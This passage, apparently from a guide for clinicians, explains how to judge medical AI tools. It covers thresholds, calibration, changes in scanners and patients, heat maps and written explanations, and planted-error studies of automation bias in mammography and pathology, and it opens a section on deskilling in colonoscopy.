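|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

The radiologists moved towards the software's setting, which suits a population where cancer is rare. In this set, about a quarter of the unflagged mammograms came from women with cancer, so a missing flag was poor reassurance. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. They always read without AI first, so practice may explain some of the change. But a missing flag is also poor reassurance in a clinic for women who have found a lump if the software is set for screening, because cancer is far more common among these women than among those being screened.

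### Probabilities and calibration

Some tools give a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are well calibrated if about 30% of patients given a figure of 30% have the disease, and likewise for other figures. If 200 patients are given a figure of about 30%, about 60 of them should have the disease. If only 20 do, the tool overstates the risk threefold, and doctors who believe it will order too many biopsies. If 120 do, the tool understates the risk, and those doctors will miss people who have the disease.

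A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every probability would leave the patients in the same order, so a measure of ranking, such as the 73% for the lung cancer dose software, would not change. Calibration alone isn't enough either. A tool that gave every woman in the screening example a 0.6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't show which women were more likely to have it.

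To check calibration, a department can group its past patients by the probability the tool gave them and count how many in each group had the disease. This check needs a fair number of patients. If the tool is well calibrated, about six of 20 patients given a 30% probability should have the disease, but chance alone could plausibly produce anything from two to ten.

### When the scanner, the patients or the guideline changes

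Performance figures apply to the conditions in which they were measured. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested software that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training images and 76.9% on images from a clinic that was not among those sources. A simpler model scored 83.6% and 77.1% on the same two sets, so the first model's advantage disappeared on the new clinic's images.

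A new scanner can change the contrast or sharpness of the images, which can raise or lower the AI's scores. A fixed threshold of 40 will then flag more or fewer women. All the mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study came from one manufacturer's machines, so the study can't show whether 40 is right for images from other manufacturers' scanners.

A change in the patient population can change the predictive value even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the screening service starts inviting younger women, of whom 20 in 10,000 have cancer. The software now flags 16 women with cancer and 499 without, so only 3% of its flags are correct. Sensitivity may fall as well, since younger women tend to have denser breasts. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the cancers the software missed were, on average, in somewhat denser breasts than the ones it flagged.

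Guidelines change too, as Watson's trainers knew, and software gives no error message when its advice goes out of date.

Clinicians can't easily notice these changes while treating patients. Sánchez discusses a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers checked it. It ranked patients poorly, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed that its calibration had drifted. A doctor can spot one absurd prediction, but she sees too few patients to tell that a predicted risk of 30% now corresponds to an actual risk of 15%. Someone has to collect outcomes from many patients and compare them with the predictions.

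### What a heat map shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, but it doesn't show what the software found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* how this can mislead. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the software used it, but the software may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

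Regulators hoped that clinicians would at least reject the AI's advice when its heat map highlighted a plainly wrong part of the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was making a patient struggle to breathe. In three cases they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and in another three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

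| Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia. The map highlights the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

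The heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may help a little, but clinicians who had them were still much less accurate than with no AI. The study measured accuracy with both good and bad advice, which matters more than whether clinicians liked the explanations.

Research on mammograms produced a similar result. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, with deliberately wrong suggestions for eight of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some could open a heat map, and others could also open a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. Neither significantly affected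 their errors. Radiologists opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little chance to help. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps to imitate real ones, so the experiment tested how people respond to plausible maps rather than how well software makes them.

More recent evidence on heat maps is no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, rated only eight studies as low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

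### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

An explanation may work better if it names a medical feature. For a 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues built software that outlined regions of a mole and described them in dermatologists' terms, such as "grey patterns". Clinicians diagnosed images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The study measured accuracy, trust and agreement with wrong advice.

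Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Adding the explanation raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without an explanation and 67.9% with one, an increase that was also not statistically significant. A hospital that judged the software by a trust questionnaire would have counted the explanations as a clear success, even though they did not clearly improve accuracy.

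The clinicians also made little use of information about the software's certainty. In the final phase, they could see whether each prediction was labeled certain or uncertain. Their average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

The 2025 study had a better result. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with an improved version of the software, which showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added, a statistically significant difference. The 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Every dermatologist also saw the images first without the explanation and then with it, so the second look may have helped as much as the explanation. The researchers tracked eye movements instead of asking about trust. Dermatologists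 fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were at least checking before they overruled it.

### Written explanations

LLMs can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the answers seem easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

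| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was right and cases where it was wrong.)

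Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to follow correct advice. They also received more correct advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate.

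To try to separate these effects, the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and found no significant advantage for the reasoning. But this excluded the cases where the format mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the reasoning. The rates for wrong advice are also uncertain because each comes from four to seven cases, and the cases were not the same for each format.

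An LLM's list of options deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it looks like good clinical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so doctors stop considering others. They also cite research showing that an LLM's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Explanations can therefore make clinicians somewhat more accurate, particularly when the explanations are short or step by step. But none of these experiments showed that adding an explanation makes clinicians significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

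### Does training in AI help?

The best-known trial of doctors trained to use AI is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and all of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

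| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Participants could choose whether to use the AI advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the cases contained no planted errors, so the averages probably understate the damage the errors did in the other half.

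The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same gap. It randomised 60 LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan to work with or without an LLM, and 58 finished. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The American trial that Germenis described was Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Sánchez reports that physicians in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

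Training may not explain the difference between the two trials, which also differed in country and cases. The American doctors scored far higher without AI than the doctors in Pakistan did, which left them less room to improve. In both trials, the LLM alone outscored the doctors who were using it. The gap in Pakistan was 11.5 points, so even trained doctors did not get the LLM's full benefit.

To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomise who receives it and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did this on a very small scale. Before reading the mammograms, radiologists watched a video on the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both, or watched no video. The four groups' errors did not differ significantly. A video is a weak form of teaching, so the result is weak evidence about a proper course, but it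 is a fair test of the short online module that many hospitals would be inclined to buy.

Information about the particular case looks more promising than general warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

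The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The researchers also inserted the errors, and other LLMs may be better at catching inserted errors than mistakes they would make themselves. Still, the physicians in both groups had already had AI training, and being told which answers to doubt improved their scores further.

### Knowing about AI and knowing the disease

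AI literacy helps clinicians understand why software can be wrong, but they usually need to know the disease to recognize an error about a particular patient. For example, Taewoo Kang could object to Watson's taxane recommendations without understanding its software because he knew which patients the supporting study had covered.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Experience in reading mammograms also affects how far wrong advice misleads radiologists. The melanoma studies are less consistent. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining moles through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from the AI's explanations, but in the 2025 study, years of experience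 made no difference.

Medical knowledge alone is also not enough. A skilled breast radiologist can't tell by looking at a mammogram that the vendor set the threshold for a different population, or that the software's probabilities have drifted since the department replaced its scanner. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had to know both that pneumonia shows in the lungs and that colour on the bones meant the model was using something else.

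A department with one afternoon for training might do better to review 20 of the tool's known errors with a specialist than to explain how neural networks work. None of these trials has compared the two, but reviewing errors would at least give staff some practice at the task they will face.

### What to be able to say before using a tool

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians published in August 2026, begins with the decision that a tool is supposed to change. If nobody can explain what should happen differently when the output appears, the tool isn't ready for practice. Before using one, a clinician should be able to state, without help from the vendor:

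- what she will do differently because of the output
- whether the number is a score or a probability, and whether anyone has checked it against local outcomes
- where the threshold is, who chose it and for which patients
- how many flags in 100 are right in her own clinic, and how often an unflagged patient has the disease
- which patients and equipment the tool was tested on, and what has changed since
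- which kinds of case it tends to get wrong, and how she would check one of those herself

For the screening software in the worked example, a good answer might be: "If it flags a mammogram, a second radiologist reads it. The score ranks mammograms and isn't a percentage. The vendor set the threshold at 40 for ordinary screening, so I don't rely on it for women who come in with a lump. About nine in 100 flagged women here have cancer, as does about one in 800 unflagged women. We rechecked those figures after changing the scanner. The software performs worst in dense breasts, so for those I compare with the previous mammogram even when it has marked nothing."

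## Measuring over-reliance with cases the AI gets wrong

A radiologist may know that the software performs worst in dense breasts and still pass a mammogram of dense breasts because the software marked nothing. Asking her how careful she is won't reveal this over-reliance, and her routine results contain too few AI errors to show it. In a planted-error test, researchers make sure the AI's advice is wrong on some past cases and compare what clinicians decide with and without that advice.

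### How the test works

1. Collect past cases whose answers don't depend on the AI, for example from a biopsy or from several years without cancer. Include cases the AI gets right, cancers it misses and healthy patients it flags.
2. Have clinicians read all the cases without AI and record their answers.
3. Wait until they have forgotten the cases. The studies described below waited between two and six weeks, or a little longer.
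4. Have the same clinicians read the cases again with the AI's output, without telling them which outputs are wrong.
5. Count the answers that changed from wrong to right, and those that changed from right to wrong.

Suppose ten radiologists each read 20 cases, which gives 200 readings.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| **Wrong at first** | 24 | 36 | 60 |
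| **Total** | 154 | 46 | 200 |

With the AI, the radiologists' accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, but they also change 10 of their 140 correct answers (7%) to wrong ones. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would assume that the AI had corrected 14 answers and done no harm.

The ten spoiled answers are 5% of all 200 readings and 7% of the readings that were right at first. Suppose the AI was wrong in 40 readings, and the radiologists were right at first in 25 of those, including all ten whose answers were spoiled. They then gave up a correct answer in 40% of the cases where wrong advice could have spoiled one. The 40% figure is the best measure of over-reliance because it counts only the readings where over-reliance could do this kind of damage. Reports of an "automation bias rate" should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

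Some answers would have changed without the AI, because radiologists don't always agree with their own readings from six weeks earlier. A careful study therefore includes a group that reads the cases twice without AI. If four of that group's 140 correct answers turn wrong on the second reading, the AI probably accounts for only about six of the ten changes in the example. Researchers can also have half of the clinicians read with the AI first, so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

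A department can run this test on its own past cases without putting patients at risk, but it shouldn't use the results to rank individuals. If the software missed 14 cancers and a radiologist finds five of them, her true detection rate for such cancers could plausibly be anything from 13% to 65%.

### What happened with early computer-aided mammography

Software that marks mammograms long predates today's neural networks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*.

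There was a reasonable case for computer-aided detection. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and that tired or distracted readers can overlook one. When researchers reviewed the last screening mammograms of women with interval cancers, 16% to 27% showed some abnormality. Readers had noticed but dismissed some of these abnormalities. They had never noticed others, and a mark from the software could at least help with those.

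In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported a test of this idea with 19 radiologists and 120 past mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer. When using it, radiologists recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2%, and 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

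Because cancer is rare in screening, the extra recalls would far outnumber the extra cancers found. If the same changes applied to 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, radiologists using the software would find about six more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. The changes in a clinic would differ, because the study used unusually difficult cancers and an artificial reading list.

American hospitals adopted the software widely, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit, according to *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. He blames how hospitals evaluated the software and how radiologists read alongside it, as well as the technology itself.

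Laboratory work supports part of that explanation. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises earlier experiments in which correct marks helped people find cancers and incorrect marks hindered them. Patterson and Kunar (2024) write in *The message matters* that misses and false alarms both increase when the software fails. Gains on the cancers the software marks can therefore cancel out losses on the ones it doesn't, in which case a study that reports only the total will find no effect. The overall figures in the 2003 experiment have this limitation because they combine both groups of cancers.

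### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard description of a finding that helps decide what happens to the woman next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. Every suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

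| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, inexperienced radiologists typically got two or three of the 12 mammograms right, and very experienced ones got five or six. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so a department that checked only those cases would have thought its juniors were as safe as its seniors.

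The experiment can't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. The inexperienced radiologists scored about 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 60% alone, for example, right advice added about 20 points and wrong advice took away about 40. A first, unaided reading provides this missing baseline.

It is more reliable to compare the radiologists with the suggestions they were given, which were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Applying the percentages in the table to those 28 and the other 12 gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Most of the radiologists would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion, since they rejected some of the correct ones and accepted most of the wrong ones.

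The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, much as months of good performance would in a hospital. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

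In a 2026 Milan study led by Pesapane and reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The researchers used real AI software but moved 30% of its recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when it appeared first, and revised towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when it appeared after they had formed their own view.

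These rates aren't comparable with the inexperienced group's 80% error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' study, which counts any mistake on a mammogram with wrong advice, whether or not it matched the advice. In the Milan study, heat maps roughly halved both rates, a better result than in the experiments on explanations described earlier. But the radiologists saw the heat maps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so familiarity may have helped.

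### When the software misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors made by a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds.

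The researchers deliberately included many cases the software got wrong. It was right about 26 women with cancer and six without, but it missed the cancer in 14 women and raised a false alarm in another 14. Tissue results or three years of follow-up showed whether each woman had cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity on the AI's 14 false alarms | 21% | 39% |
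| Fixations per second on the missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation on the false alarms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

(A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot.)

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader found about ten without AI and five or six with it. All the readers worked without AI first, but practice is unlikely to explain the drop because it would normally improve their performance. All four differences in the table were statistically significant. The readers' eye movements did not change when the software was right.

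On the AI's false alarms, the median reader had a specificity of 39%, so she would still have recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women, compared with 11 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the radiologists handled the false alarms well and maintained good specificity, which makes the result sound better than it was. People also found these mammograms suspicious, and some of the improvement may come from seeing them a second time.

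The software's scores may also have helped, because a low score on a suspicious area can reassure a reader even though the mark counts as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it.

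Lowering the threshold would reduce missed cancers but add marks. Median reading time was already 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

### Why a missing mark misled more than a false alarm

A false alarm shows the radiologist where to check. She can look at the tissue under the mark, recognise a harmless cyst or overlapping tissue, and move on. When the software fails to mark a cancer, she can find the error only by searching both breasts as thoroughly as she would without the software, so it doesn't save her the work she hoped it would.

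People who use AI in a clinic also learn to doubt its flags and trust their absence. In the earlier screening example, only 9% of flags were right, but 99.9% of the women without a flag were healthy. Radiologists in a large trial of real screening seem to have been suspicious of the AI's flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists may have dismissed the AI's flags too readily, but only follow-up of the women they didn't recall can settle that.

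Habit can't be the whole explanation, because Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of working with AI. The marks also affect where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area of the cancer. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the marks are in the right place.

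When computer-aided detection misses a cancer on a mammogram, it may still mark other areas. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search the marked area first and then search the rest less. A radiologist may therefore spend time dismissing a false alarm in one breast and search less in the other, where the cancer is.

Even so, the eye movements changed too little to account for the missed cancers. Readers fixated about 6% less often, but their sensitivity fell by almost half. Some of them probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it. The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, which used software from the same company, supports this explanation. In one reading position, assessments changed from positive to negative on 66 mammograms after AI was added, and from negative to positive on only two. In the other position, the figures were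 102 and four. Of the 168 mammograms reassessed as negative, 57 were from women with cancer. Radiologists were more likely to drop a correct suspicion because of the AI when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they saw calcium deposits.

This suggests a simpler explanation for Taib and colleagues' results. With AI, the readers may have recalled fewer of the women they were unsure about, which improved specificity when those women were healthy and reduced sensitivity when they had cancer. Better performance on false alarms is therefore weak evidence that readers were thinking critically about the AI, unless they also kept finding the cancers it missed.

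Less experienced clinicians may be more vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow advice that rated a mammogram as more serious than it was. A department with trainees should include both false alarms and missed findings in its tests.

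### Estimating tumour cells under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment on anchoring also shows how easily a low rate can be misread. The 28 experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated tumour cells in the same 20 images with and without AI. The researchers had trained the AI model on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers didn't have to invent errors.

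The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above 25% when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

The experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, they crossed the line to agree with the AI, and 29 of those changes were helpful and 38 harmful. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%. But the 560 include every estimate for which the AI was right and every one the expert had already got wrong alone. Wrong advice could not have spoiled a correct answer in either case, so the rate among the remaining estimates must be higher than 7%. In the worked example at the start of this section, the figure equivalent to the researchers'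 7% is 5%.

The harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones even though AI made the estimates more accurate on average. For example, suppose a sample contains 26% tumour cells. A pathologist who estimates 34% alone and 24% with AI has reduced her error from eight points to two, but has moved to the wrong side of the cut-off. Anyone testing such a tool should measure its effect on the decision as well as on the accuracy of the estimate.

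The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful changes were equally common with and without it, at 19 out of 280 estimates each. But in those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference in frequency. A ten-second countdown is also quite different from the pressure of having too many slides to review in an afternoon.

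The experts' average reliance was 0.51 on a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Agreeing with the software may have made them more confident, or confidence may have made them less careful. In either case, a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is poor evidence that she has checked it.

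### From the test to the clinic

These percentages estimate what clinicians do once the AI has made a mistake, not how often errors occur in practice. The advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and 47% in Taib and colleagues'. In the second study, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The software in the screening example missed 12 cancers among 10,000 women, a rate nearly 200 times lower. To find out how much harm results, a department also needs to know how often its AI makes the kind of mistake being tested.

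Radiologists may also behave differently in a clinic. They may be more careful when a real woman's health depends on the reading, and they usually have her earlier mammograms and often a second reader. But Kunar notes that people are worse at finding rare things, and months of accurate output may make radiologists less watchful than they are in a test. Nobody has measured which of these effects is greater.

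A rough calculation shows how the two numbers combine. Suppose that AI raises radiologists' sensitivity from 80% to 88% on the cancers it finds. Suppose also that it lowers their sensitivity from 71% to 39% on the cancers it misses, as in Taib and colleagues' study. The gain is 8 percentage points, the loss is 32, and they balance when:

8 × share of cancers the AI finds = 32 × share of cancers the AI misses

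The break-even miss rate is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 32) = 20%. If the AI misses a larger share of cancers than that, radiologists find fewer overall with it than without it.

| Cancers the AI misses | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.6% | 85.6% | +6 points |
| 10% | 79.1% | 83.1% | +4 points |
| 20% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 0 |
| 30% | 77.3% | 73.3% | −4 points |

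If the AI missed 10% of cancers, for example, it would mark 900 of every 1,000. Radiologists using it would find 72 more of those 900 than they would alone, but among the other 100 they would miss cancers in 32 women that they would have found without it. Assistance would still be worthwhile, because radiologists would find 40 more cancers overall.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The 80% and 88% are invented.** They are close to the 81.7% and 87.2% that Gommers and colleagues measured, but those figures cover all cancers, including any the AI missed, and the difference between them could be due to chance.
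- **The 71% and 39% apply elsewhere.** They are medians from ten readers and 14 selected cancers.
- **The gain and loss stay the same whatever the miss rate.** In reality, readers might become more careful with software they know to be poor.
- **Only the number of cancers found matters.** The calculation ignores false alarms, reading time, second readers and how dangerous each cancer is.

The break-even point is sensitive to these numbers. It would rise to 33% if the loss were 16 points instead of 32, and fall to 11% if the gain were 4 points instead of 8.

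Real miss rates fall on both sides of 20%. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, tested software on mammograms from 204 women with breast cancer. It missed about 15% of the cancers on the mammograms taken at diagnosis and 33% on earlier ones. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the software at its screening threshold missed 118 of 379 cancers, or 31%. At that rate, the calculation predicts that sensitivity will fall by about 4 percentage points, and the radiologists' sensitivity fell by 6. One rough match doesn't validate the model, but it shows that real software can fall on the harmful side of the break-even point. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, sensitivity was higher with AI.

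A department that wants to use its own figures should first separate the cancers its software missed into those a radiologist could have seen and those that were invisible on the mammogram. Radiologists working alone wouldn't have found the invisible ones, so the software's failure to flag them can't have done any harm. The 14 cancers in Taib and colleagues' study were mostly visible, since the median reader found 71% of them unaided. If half of a department's missed cancers were invisible, a raw miss rate of 20% would overstate the harm, and radiologists would still do better with the software than without it.

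## Testing whether skills decline when the AI is switched off

Tests with planted errors measure how clinicians perform while using the AI. The best-known studies of how they perform without it, after a period of use, come from colonoscopy. A Polish study found that experienced doctors did worse without the AI than they had before they started using it, while studies in Japan and Norway found no decline.

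### Why researchers count adenomas

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a doctor who finds one during a colonoscopy can usually remove it. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the colonoscopy or to die of it. A hospital can calculate the ADR from its ordinary records, without setting up a test.

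The adenoma detection rate (ADR) depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a doctor who starts seeing younger patients will appear to lose skill. The ADR also counts a tiny growth the same as a large one that is close to becoming cancer.

### The fall in four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were in the ACCEPT trial, which switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies without it.

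The researchers compared those unaided examinations with the ones the same doctors had done in the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Three months before AI | Three months after, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
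| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

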